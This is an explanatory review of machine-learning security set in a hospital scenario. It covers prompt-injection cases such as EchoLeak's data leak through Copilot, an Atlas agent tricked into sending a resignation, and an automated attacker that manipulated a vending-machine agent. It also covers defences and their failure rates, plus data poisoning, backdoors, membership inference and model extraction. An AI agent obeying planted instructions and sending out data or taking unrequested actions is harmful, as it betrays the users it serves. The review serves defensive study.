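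Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) took a similar view. It compared the problem to scams and social engineering, and said that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees difficult. Training might still make successful attacks extremely rare, because the lack of a built-in boundary does not set a minimum failure rate. But a low average failure rate is weaker than a guarantee when the attacker chooses the input. David C's argument is convincing for the model on its own, but it does not rule out a boundary in the software around the model, which is where he recommends putting one.

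### How EchoLeak worked

In June 2025, the company Aim Security described a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. The leak had three stages:

1. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. This was the untrusted text.
2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, so the instructions and the private data were in the same input.
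3. Copilot's answer included a web address with some of the private data in it. The employee's software contacted that address automatically when it displayed the answer, which sent the data out.

In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) describes EchoLeak as needing no user interaction. The employee did have to use Copilot, but didn't have to click a link or open the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

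The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of them would have stopped this attack, but a Copilot that could not read outside emails could not answer questions about a supplier's message either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) reports a related rule from Meta that an agent should have no more than two of the three in a session unless a person approves its actions. The OWASP researcher, Ariel Fogel, warned that some attacks work with only two.

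In one of OpenAI's own tests, an automated attacker planted an email in the inbox of a user of Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. The attack needed untrusted text and a way to send messages, but no private data. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

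Researchers found both flaws, and known criminal cases appear to be few. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, still puts prompt injection first among threats to language-model applications (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*).

### Training a model to rank instructions

One defence trains the model to give some sources priority over others. OpenAI's order, from highest to lowest, is system, developer, user, tool, so an instruction in a retrieved letter ranks below the doctor's request. In OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), each training task contains two conflicting instructions. For example, the higher-ranking instruction might be to answer only "yes" or "no", and the lower-ranking one to say something else. A short program checks whether the answer satisfies the higher-ranking instruction, and the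 model gets a reward if it does.

This training raised a small model's score on conflicts between system and user from 84% to 95%. Its score on a test of difficult science questions stayed at 83%, but its win rate in chat comparisons with o1, an older model, fell from 71% to 66%. *SecOPD* (2026) found that a model trained with another defence got 46 maths problems wrong that the original model had answered correctly. Only four of these were reasoning errors, while in 20 the final answer switched to an unrelated problem.

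OpenAI has since trained its models against GPT-Red, a language model it built to attack them. In training, GPT-Red received a reward for each successful attack, and the defending models received one for resisting the attack and still completing the user's task. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the attacking model found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, while human attackers did so in 13%. The model also attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

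OpenAI used these attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which then failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI says the training did not reduce the model's ordinary capabilities. The success rate of indirect injections fell to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, although the test used the same kind of attacker as the training.

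### Detecting suspicious text

A second model can scan documents for instructions before the assistant uses them. But legitimate hospital letters contain many instructions, such as a request to repeat a scan in six weeks. A strict filter would remove these as well, and one that blocks known phrases would miss an attack worded differently.

*AutoDojo* measured this trade-off with a filter called PIGuard. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with DeepSeek-v4-Pro as the agent. In the table, task success is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed when nobody attacked.

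| Defence | Attack | Attack success | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fixed | Under 10% | 89.5% |
| PIGuard | Fixed | 0.0% | 54.4% |
| PIGuard | Generated by AutoDojo | 8.2% | 54.4% |

With PIGuard, the agent did over a third less useful work and remained vulnerable to newer attacks, although testing with only the fixed attack would have made the defence look complete.

Attacks can also fail because the agent does very little. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the default settings, but the researchers saw in the records that the agent often put off financial tasks when details were missing. They therefore told it that it had enough information to act, so that they could test the defence rather than the agent's hesitation.

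Filters can work better as one layer among several. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an attacker that tried and combined known techniques, making 100 attempts in each environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5 without added safeguards, 8.0% of attempts succeeded. The original safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, but improved ones, including better filters, cut it to 1.4%.

### Limiting what the text can affect

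A designer can restrict what any outside text can do, rather than try to recognise bad text. David C quotes a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's letter would then have no more access to patient records than the stranger has.

CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, allows more than this. It splits the work between two models. If a doctor asks the assistant to send Dr Lee a summary of a referral letter, the first model sees only that request and writes a short program:

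letter = fetch the referral letter

summary = summarise(letter)

address = look up Dr Lee in the hospital directory

send(address, summary)

The second model reads the letter and writes the summary, but it cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks which values came from the letter, and checks the hospital's rules before sending anything. An instruction in the letter cannot add a recipient or fetch another patient's record, because the program existed before either model saw the letter. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so rewording the instruction does not help the attacker.

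The letter can still corrupt the summary. If it causes the second model to leave out the nodule, the software will send the incomplete summary to the right doctor. The design also works poorly for requests such as "do whatever the letter asks", because the first model cannot plan the steps without seeing the letter. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used nearly three times as many tokens.

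Simpler restrictions can fail if they do not account for where an instruction came from. Fogel said that lists of approved commands had made some attacks easier because the lists already included the commands the attacker needed. Asking a doctor to approve each outgoing message would help, but she would have to check each one properly, which would take up some of the time the assistant saves.

### Repeated attempts

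An attacker who can send one letter can usually send more. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that single strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and 99% in 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so the attempts were not independent. Some scenarios probably resist nearly every attack, while others fail after a few attempts. An agent can therefore be unsafe on a few tasks even if its overall success rate per attack is low.

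Results for newer models also depend on what the test counts as a success and whether the attacker can adapt. VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.8, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported those for Opus 5.

| Model and test | Did the attacker adapt? | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding, single attempts | Yes | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards |
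| Claude Opus 5, 129 browser scenarios | Not stated | 3.7%, or 0% with safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's automated attacker, average per attempt | Yes, but OpenAI had trained the model against this kind of attacker | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan's 1,810 selected attacks, within 15 attempts | No | 8.5% with safeguards |

The number of attempts can account for part of the difference between the two Astra results. If each attempt succeeds 0.21% of the time, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed 3.1% of the time. The remaining difference may come from attacks unlike those in Astra's training. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 27.0% of the time on the Gray Swan test, so the improvement also held against attacks from outside OpenAI. The models in the new family did not all improve equally. Cross gives GPT-6 Sol a score of 97.13% against indirect attacks, or a failure rate of about 2.9%.

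### Whether anyone claims a complete solution

Opus 5's result of zero successful attacks comes closest to a claim that the problem is solved, but it applies only with two added layers, one that scans incoming text and another that blocks dangerous actions. The sample was also limited. If the true failure rate were 2.3% per scenario, a test of 129 independent scenarios would still produce no failures about 5% of the time. On Gray Swan's general test, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts.

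The companies' explicit statements are more cautious. Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" when it released Opus 4.5, and added that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the problem was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In its September 2026 report on Astra, OpenAI called the model its most robust so far and its test of direct injection saturated, but did not claim to have eliminated the attack. David C advises organisations that cannot accept the remaining risk to consider whether to use a language model for the task at all.

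## How attacks help one another and how defences conflict

Researchers usually test one attack against one defence, but the hospitals face every kind of attacker at once. One attacker may produce something that another needs, or change the model so that someone else's attack works better. The hospitals' defence against one attack may also make a different attack easier.

### Sharing queries and copies

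An attacker looking for a small change that makes a model classify a diseased scan as healthy may send the model thousands of queries and keep only the one that works. In their 2026 framework for attackers who cooperate, Duddu and colleagues point out that the discarded queries and their answers could help another attacker copy the model. The two attackers could split the cost of the queries, or one could sell the answers to the other.

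An attacker searching for a scan that misleads a very simple model can use the model's answers to copy it as well. Estimating one gradient for an image with 3,072 values takes 6,144 answers, which are also enough to solve for every parameter of a logistic regression that returns exact probabilities. The answers are less useful for copying a neural network, because every query lies close to the same scan and shows little about how the network treats other scans. Duddu and colleagues credit this way of combining attacks to earlier work and did not measure it.

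They did test five other combinations. In one, a copied model helped with distribution inference, in which an attacker works out an overall property of the training data. The attacker had to decide whether men made up 45% or 55% of a set of celebrity photographs. The attack was right 70% of the time with independently trained shadow models, and 98% to 99% with shadow models copied from the target. When the choice was between 47.5% and 52.5%, using copied models raised accuracy from 55% to at least 96.5%. A competitor could use the same method to estimate what share of the hospitals' patients belong to a particular group.

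Three of the tests began with records reconstructed from gradients, which a dishonest server might obtain in federated learning. Using these records to train the shadow models helped the likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, only a little. On one set of images, its true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 1.5% to 3.5% when reconstructions replaced half of the attacker's own data. When they replaced three-quarters, it fell to 2.1%, perhaps because errors in the reconstructions had added up.

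The fifth test supported a prediction that poisoning makes a model harder to copy. With 5% poison, copies of one image classifier matched its predictions on 40% of test images, compared with 67% without poison. But the poison also cut the classifier's accuracy from 62% to 34%, so the result may not apply to a subtle backdoor that leaves accuracy unchanged.

### Poison that exposes other people's records

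*Truth Serum* (2022) showed that an attacker who adds records to a training set can make the model reveal more about other people's records. The attacker needs to contribute data and query the finished model, but does not need to see the other records or control the training. To test whether a particular record was in the training data, the attacker must already have that record, and adds several copies of it with the wrong label.

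Suppose the target is an ordinary healthy scan. Without poison, the model might give "healthy" a probability of 95% if it had not trained on the scan and 99% if it had. The losses, 0.05 and 0.01, are hard to tell apart. The attacker adds four copies of the scan labelled "ill". If the real record is absent, every label for this scan in the training data is "ill", and the probability of "healthy" might fall to 1%. If the real record is present, one label in five is "healthy", and the probability might be 20%. The losses are then 4.6 and 1.6, which are easy to tell apart.

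*Truth Serum* showed that poisoning less than 0.1% of the training data made attacks on chosen records 10 to 100 times as effective. An attacker who controlled half the data could make inferences about all the other records with eight times the precision, without choosing targets in advance. Cryptography that hides each hospital's records during joint training does not prevent this, because a dishonest hospital needs only its own records and the finished model.

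### Secrets the attacker has never seen

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) shows how poisoning can help an attacker extract secrets. The attacker knows the form of a record, such as a sentence giving Alice's social security number, but not the number itself. The attack adds about 100 decoy sentences with random numbers and makes training raise the model's loss on them. Training on the real sentence lowers the loss on the true number, so that number becomes the only likely way to complete the sentence.

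Ordinary training would lower the loss on the decoys too, so the attacker needs a way to reverse that effect. The table shows three versions of the attack on nine language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Each version targeted 100 secrets, and the attacker could only query the finished model.

| Attacker's access during training | Secrets with a probability above 50%, no attack | With the attack |
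|---|---|---|
| Can change the loss function and add data | 0–1% | 99–100% |
| Controls one of ten clients in federated learning | 0–7% | 83–100% |
| Can only add data, but has another model of the same design | 0–1% | 54–100% |

In the version that only adds data, the attacker uses the other model to find a short string of tokens that goes before each decoy. Ordinary training on the decoy with this string then tends to raise the loss on the decoy without it. In a test on one secret, 100 decoys raised the secret's probability to 44%, but 50 raised it only to 9%, and 500 or more also worked less well than 100. Outside the federated tests, the models were trained for 20 passes over their data, which probably made memorisation easier than in the usual training of a large language model.

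In the federated version, a variant of Krum failed to exclude the malicious client. A method that compares the directions of the updates excluded it without rejecting any honest client, but a server using secure aggregation could not run this method.

Al Mamun and colleagues also claim to bypass differential privacy. Training with clipped and noisy gradients stopped the poisoned model from producing the secret, so they used a second attack that ranks candidate numbers by how sharply the loss rises when some digits change. They tested it on one secret in a model with 124 million parameters. The third column gives the difference between the secret's score and the average decoy's, in standard deviations.

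| ε | Loss on held-back text | Secret's score | Secret's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.81 | −0.67 | Top 100 |
| 100 | 4.01 | −0.59 | Top 100 |
| 500 | 3.76 | 0.22 | Top 50 |
| Infinite | 3.20 | 1.37 | Top 5 |
| Infinite | 1.90 | 2.92 | First |
| Infinite | 0.71 | 17.62 | First |

The secret ranked first only when ε was infinite, meaning the training had no privacy guarantee. Those runs clipped the gradients but added very little noise. At ε = 10, the secret scored below the average decoy. If the scores followed a normal curve, about three-quarters of the decoys would have ranked above it, so the secret would place in the top 100 only if the list had no more than about 130 candidates.

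The result at ε = 10 is therefore consistent with the guarantee. For a random nine-digit number and δ = 0, the guarantee limits the chance that a single guess is right to e¹⁰ × 0.000000001, or about 0.00002. At ε = 100, it sets no useful limit. The experiment does show how much a real guarantee can raise the model's loss. At ε = 10 the loss was about 4.8 even without poison, compared with 0.68 in the run with the least noise. A developer who reduces the noise to restore accuracy may lose the guarantee, even while still using a training method known for privacy.

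### Defences that increase another risk

Some conflicts come from the defender's own choices, which Duddu and colleagues surveyed in 2023. The best-known case is adversarial training, in which the model trains on altered copies of each record. Each record can then influence more of the model's behaviour than in ordinary training, which can make members of the training set easier to recognise.

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six defences against evasion and found that they could increase the membership advantage (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) by up to 4.5 times. For example, an attack that is right 55% of the time on equal numbers of members and non-members has an advantage of 10 percentage points. An advantage 4.5 times as large would be 45 points, which corresponds to an accuracy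 of 72.5%.

The conflict may not be inevitable. In 2020, Jamie Hayes found that the effect depends on the amount of training data, and that in some settings ordinary models overfit more than robust ones. Song and colleagues measured an average advantage, so the 4.5-fold increase may not apply to the patients most at risk.

A defence can also move the risk to other people. Wang and Luan describe a defence in which the provider subtly alters its model's answers so that anyone who trains on them gets a copy with a backdoor. This may deter a competitor, but doctors who buy the competitor's product would unknowingly be using a backdoored model.

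### Fooling a membership test

Membership tests can also serve as evidence. A photographer might use one to argue that a company trained on her picture, or a regulator to check that a model no longer depends on a deleted record. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed that a slight change to an image can make the test give the wrong answer.

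The method is the reverse of evasion, because it changes the input to lower the loss on the correct answer. After its first training step, the toy diagnostic model gives a patient with a marker of 2 a score of 0.75 and a loss of 0.0625. Increasing the marker to 2.1 raises the score to 0.78 and lowers the loss to 0.048. A membership test based on low loss is then more likely to classify this record as training data.

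Gao and colleagues changed each pixel value by at most 4/255 and used the test to try to separate the altered images from real members. On four sets of images, the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where the test makes both kinds of mistake equally often) ranged from 59.8% to 89.7%. Guessing would give 50%, so the test tended to rate the altered images as more likely to be members than the real members.

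The experiment assumed white-box access, although an attacker without such access could estimate the gradients from queries. It also only made unused images look like training images, not the reverse. It is therefore better evidence that someone could falsely accuse a model's owner of using a picture than that an owner could hide having used one.

An auditor can look for signs of the change in the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shrinks as the loss approaches its lowest point. In the toy model, the gradient's size falls from 0.15 to 0.132. Altered images tended to have smaller gradients than real members, even when the model was equally confident about both. Gao and colleagues used this difference to detect altered images, and they argue that an attacker who tries to avoid detection must accept a weaker attack. An auditor could also avoid much of the problem by getting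 the image from a source the claimant does not control.

### Limiting leakage and poisoning together

Differential privacy limits the influence of any one record, including a poisoned one, so it protects against both leakage and poisoning. To see how far this protection extends, let D₀ be the honest dataset, and add poisoned records one at a time to get D₁, D₂ and so on up to Dₖ. Let P(D) be the probability that training on dataset D gives a model with the wrong diagnosis the attacker wants. When δ = 0, the definition of differential privacy gives:

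P(D₁) ≤ e^ε × P(D₀)

P(D₂) ≤ e^ε × P(D₁) ≤ e^(2ε) × P(D₀)

Each further record adds another factor of e^ε, so after k records:

P(Dₖ) ≤ e^(kε) × P(D₀)

The table shows how quickly this limit weakens when ε = 1. The last two columns give the attacker's maximum chance of success if, without poison, the same wrong diagnosis would have occurred 1% or 0.001% of the time.

| Poisoned records | Factor | Limit starting from 1% | Limit starting from 0.001% |
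|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.0027% |
| 5 | 148 | No useful limit | 0.15% |
| 10 | 22,026 | No useful limit | 22% |

These are worst cases, and five records might achieve far less in practice. But the hospitals would need ε = 0.005 to limit the effect of 200 poisoned scans to the factor of 2.7 that ε = 1 allows for a single scan. The noise this requires would probably make the model of little use for diagnosing rare diseases.

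*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) proves a similar limit for any non-negative measure of how far the attacker falls short of the goal. When δ is above zero, the proof also requires the measure to have a maximum. Only the training must be random, so each diagnosis needs one run of the model instead of the thousands that randomised smoothing requires. *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023) uses the result to limit both the loss of accuracy and the success of a chosen attack.

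### Testing combinations

If the hospitals want both adversarial training and private training, they need to test the two together as well as separately to see how they interact. This means training four versions of the model (one with neither defence, two with one defence each and one with both) and running every relevant attack on all four. Duddu and colleagues used 64 shadow models to run LiRA against one target. With 64 shadow models for each version, testing all four would take 256 extra training runs, and adding a third defence would double the total.

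The hospitals should also repeat the comparison with different random starting points, because a small change in leakage may be due to chance rather than a defence. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* checks whether individual results recur across such runs. It also sets the attack's thresholds using shadow models instead of the target's own data, and assumes that at most 10% of the people tested were in the training data. With these changes, LiRA was less effective than earlier tests suggested.

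Even a careful privacy test on clean data would miss the attack in *Truth Serum*. The hospitals therefore need to poison a test version of the training set and measure how much more the model reveals about the targeted patients. If they plan to use membership tests as evidence, they also need to include slightly altered scans.

To measure the risk of copying, the hospitals should give the copier the queries left over from an evasion test and combine the queries from several accounts, because attackers who cooperate can pool their answers. They also need to report accuracy on rare diseases separately for each combination of defences, since an average over all patients could hide a large loss there.

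## Does what makes a model useful also make it attackable?

Many of the hospitals' defences make the model less useful to its doctors. Noise hides individual patients but obscures rare diseases, and adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary scans. A general argument would explain why:

1. A model can learn only if its training data affect it.
2. Its answers are useful only if they carry information about what it has learned, which sometimes includes information about particular records.
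3. The calculations that improve a model can also find harmful changes to its data or inputs.
4. A useful model is therefore exposed to attack.

Each premise could be true even if the effect were tiny, so the argument does not show that the exposure is serious.

### How much one record has to matter

Suppose the hospitals count how many of 10,000 patients respond to a drug that works for 30% of people. Between groups of this size, the count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 46. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most one, so differential privacy with ε = 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of only about 1.4, which barely changes the result. In a group of ten patients, the standard deviation from chance is also about 1.4, so the same noise roughly doubles the variance.

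A model therefore has to depend on its training records as a whole, but it does not have to depend much on any single record unless that record represents a rare group, the case that Feldman's theorem covers. This helps against an attacker who wants to learn about one patient or can add only one false record. It helps much less against an attacker who supplies a large share of the data, because a model that ignored that much of its data would learn little.

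### What an answer has to reveal

A service that diagnoses scans has to give the doctor the model's output for each scan she submits, so it exposes something about the model almost by definition. Each answer may reveal little, however. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so identifying one model among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities takes at least 1,000 answers in the worst case.

A useful model does not necessarily expose its training data. If the hospitals have thousands of similar pneumonia scans, the model might give a new patient a 97% probability of pneumonia whether or not one particular scan was among them. The answer helps her doctor but reveals almost nothing about that scan. Dinur and Nissim showed that the risk grows when a service accurately answers many questions about a small group.

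### Attacks without gradients

Gradients make an attack more efficient, but an attacker can search at random instead, as the Square Attack does. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how a random search could work against a malware detector.

The attacker needs a small change in the input to change the model's output a lot. Wang calls this sensitivity a double-edged sword, because a classifier also needs it to distinguish classes that differ only slightly. The last layer of most classifiers multiplies an image's internal features by a list of weights for each class. Another design measures the distance from the features to a typical example of each class. If the lists of features and the typical examples have equal lengths, Wang's average angles for two networks imply that a 10% change in the features can alter the correct class's score by up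 to 25% in the first design and 8% in the second.

This calculation does not show which design is safer, because the decision depends on the gap between two classes' scores, and both designs separate any two classes with a flat boundary in feature space. Wang's experiment is better evidence. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the distance-based classifier kept high accuracy under very small attacks that made the standard one fail. But distance-based classifiers tend to be less accurate on large datasets with many classes.

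### The evidence from human vision

People recognise objects despite many pixel changes that fool models. This matters for a list of explanations in Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, for why every known classifier was vulnerable:

- no robust classifier exists;
- finding one takes too much training data;
- the data are sufficient, but the computation would take too long;
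- nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

Human vision is evidence against the first explanation, at least for everyday images. However, the comparison is not quite fair, because an attacker can calculate a network's gradients but not a person's. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* found that some changes designed to fool models also mislead people who see the image only briefly.

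### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. In a hospital version, half the patients are ill (y = 1) and half are healthy (y = −1). Each record contains one strong sign and d weak ones:

strong sign = y with probability 0.95, and −y otherwise

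each weak sign = η × y + random noise with standard deviation 1

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, one weak sign identifies the right class only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it identifies the right class 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every value by 0.06 can move an ill patient's expected average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the average is then right only 0.1% of the time. The strong sign is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn 1 into −1.

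A more sophisticated classifier cannot avoid the conflict. Suppose it is wrong about 1% of healthy patients. A misleading strong sign appears in 5% of healthy patients, so the classifier can be wrong about at most a fifth of that group. The attack makes an ill patient with a correct strong sign look exactly like a healthy patient in that group, so the classifier must call at least four-fifths of such ill patients healthy. Ill patients with a correct strong sign make up 95% of all ill patients, which limits accuracy under attack to a fifth of 95%, or 19%. The other 5% of ill patients cannot raise this limit, because classifying them correctly would cause more errors among healthy patients.

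If the strong sign is right with probability p, the general limit is:

accuracy under attack ≤ p / (1 − p) × error rate without an attack

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 96% accurate on unaltered records can be at most 76% accurate under attack. More data does not help, because the conflict is in the distribution. The theorem assumes that the strong sign is imperfect and that the attacker can change each value by at least 2η, enough to reverse the weak signs.

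Tsipras and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen with real images. People are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because models use fragile patterns that people ignore. In their experiments, adversarial training could improve accuracy on unaltered images when training data were scarce, but reduced it with the full datasets.

### Whether real images force the conflict

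Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the conflict comes from current training methods, not from the images. They measured the distance between images of different classes as the largest difference in any one pixel value. The table gives the smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class.

| Dataset | Usual attack bound | Smallest distance | Distance divided by bound |
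|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.812 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 | 7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.110 | 3.5 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.224 | 45 |

They also prove that if all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every image correctly even after any change smaller than r. It gives an altered image the class of the nearest possible unaltered image. On CIFAR-10, for example, an altered image is within 0.031 of the original but at least 0.189 from the nearest training image of another class. In the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, random noise makes the classes overlap, so the images do not meet the proof's separation condition.

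This is a good reply to the claim that the usual benchmarks make the conflict unavoidable, but it does not show that anyone can learn the robust classifier. The classifier in the proof needs every possible image of each class, and the hospitals have only a sample. Two unrelated photographs usually differ greatly at some pixel even if they show the same kind of object, so these distances are little help in classifying a new photograph. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy on new data and that real tasks may be harder than tidy benchmarks. In chest scans, for example, early disease may look very similar to healthy tissue.

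Their experiments narrowed the gap but did not close it. Adding dropout during training raised one defended network's accuracy on unaltered house numbers from 91.9% to 94.1%, and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout still scored higher on unaltered images, at 96.7%. The accuracy losses that Bunzel measured in later models show that better training had not removed the gap by 2024.

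### More data for robustness

A robust classifier may exist but take more data to learn. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studied two classes centred on opposite points, with normally distributed noise around each. Suppose each record has 10,000 values that average 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, with noise of standard deviation 6. The learner is not given this pattern. It reverses the signs of healthy patients' values, averages the training records, and uses the averages as weights.

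With one training record, the weights contain large random errors. These mostly cancel when the model scores a new patient, so it is still right about 99.7% of the time. But an attacker can exploit the errors, because an attack can change a linear score by up to r times the total size of the weights. The table shows approximate results for an ill patient with r = 0.25.

| Training records | Average score | Standard deviation | Largest reduction by an attacker | Accuracy under attack |
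|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 3,650 | 12,100 | 28% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,290 | 4,300 | Over 99.9% |

Schmidt and colleagues prove that, in a version of the task where one record is enough for ordinary accuracy, any method, not just this one, needs at least r²√d / log d records to be robust, up to a constant factor. Here d is the number of input values.

This result depends on the kind of data. When every value is either 1 or −1, rounding an altered value to the nearer of the two removes any change smaller than 1, and one record is again enough. In the earlier example, rounding scans to the nearest tenth did not give this protection because many pixels were close to a rounding threshold.

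The extra data also need not have labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled records, used it to label many others, and trained a robust classifier on both sets. They proved that in the task with normally distributed noise, this method achieves robust accuracy with no more true labels than ordinary accuracy requires. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) shows that one labelled record can suffice if there are enough unlabelled ones.

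More training data can improve accuracy both under attack and on unaltered images. Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to the CIFAR-10 training data. Their model was 62.5% accurate under attack and 89.7% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 55.4% and 84.9% for TRADES, the earlier defence they built on.

Hospitals often have many scans without a confirmed diagnosis, but few of these will show a rare disease. In a version of the theory where only a tenth of the unlabelled records are relevant, the method needs ten times as many relevant records, and so 100 times as many records in total. If hospitals collect the extra records from the web, they give poisoners another way to insert malicious data.

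### Limits on computation

Even with enough data, finding a robust classifier may take too much computation. Bubeck and colleagues studied learners that see only approximate averages over the data, a category that includes most standard training methods. They constructed a task that such learners can solve easily when there is no attacker. A robust classifier for the task exists, and a modest number of records is enough to identify it, but any such learner would need exponentially many queries for these averages to find it.

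*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) describes a task in which each record starts with a digit that gives its class, 0 or 1, followed by a long string of digits. In class 1 the string is random, and in class 0 it comes from a generator whose output only looks random. An ordinary classifier reads the first digit. If an attacker sets that digit to 0 in every record, a classifier has to tell the two kinds of string apart. A secret key makes this possible, but learning to do it from examples would mean breaking the generator, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

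These examples show that a task can be easy to learn but practically impossible to learn robustly, though not that recognising lung disease is such a task. Degwekar and colleagues prove that any task of this kind would provide a basis for cryptography. They would be very surprised if image classification did so, and suggest that researchers may not have found the right algorithm for natural tasks.

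They are more optimistic than the theorem justifies. Under the theorem, a task is hard only if one efficient attack reduces every efficiently learned classifier to guessing. A task on which the best trainable classifier kept 75% accuracy under attack would not meet this definition, but 75% could still be too low for a hospital.

Limited computing power can also constrain attackers. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a task in which harmful changes exist but an attacker with realistic computing power rarely finds them. No one has shown that ordinary image classifiers have this protection.

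### Whether "the same mathematics" explains anything

Almost any calculation uses addition and multiplication, so saying that learning and attacks use the same mathematics explains little. To make the claim informative, we have to name an operation that learning needs and predict what would happen to the attack without it.

| Attack | Shared operation | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Adding up many weak signals in an input | Many small changes no longer add up to a large one |
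| Poisoning and backdoors | Fitting parameters to the supplied records | False records have no effect |
| Membership inference | Lowering the loss on each training record | Members no longer have unusually low losses |
| Recovering records from gradients | Multiplying a unit's error by its input | Division no longer recovers the input |
| Model extraction | Returning the function's output | The attacker has nothing to imitate |
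| Prompt injection | Letting retrieved text affect the next token | The planted instruction has no effect |
| Reading packet sizes | None | The attack would also work on words typed and sent one at a time by a person |

A defence can reduce risk without making the model less useful, even when the attack relies on the same operation that makes the model useful. For example, the random image alterations that Rahmani and colleagues tested reduced leakage and raised accuracy. By this argument, a defence should make the model less useful only when it removes dependence that the model needs.

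### What real attackers do

Criminals don't necessarily use the attacks that work in experiments. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers mostly use simple tactics against machine learning systems, and that security staff therefore give little priority to defences developed by researchers. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who computed gradients.

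*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats this finding for systems that detect network intrusions. It points out that attackers normally cannot see such a system's gradients or query it freely, and that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical. But it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of known cases rather than conducting an independent search.

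Studies of how AI is used in practice also suggest that researchers have concentrated on unrealistic cases. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared the six most studied attacks with how organisations use AI. They note that researchers often test a model alone, although it is usually part of a larger system. An attacker may find another part easier to attack.

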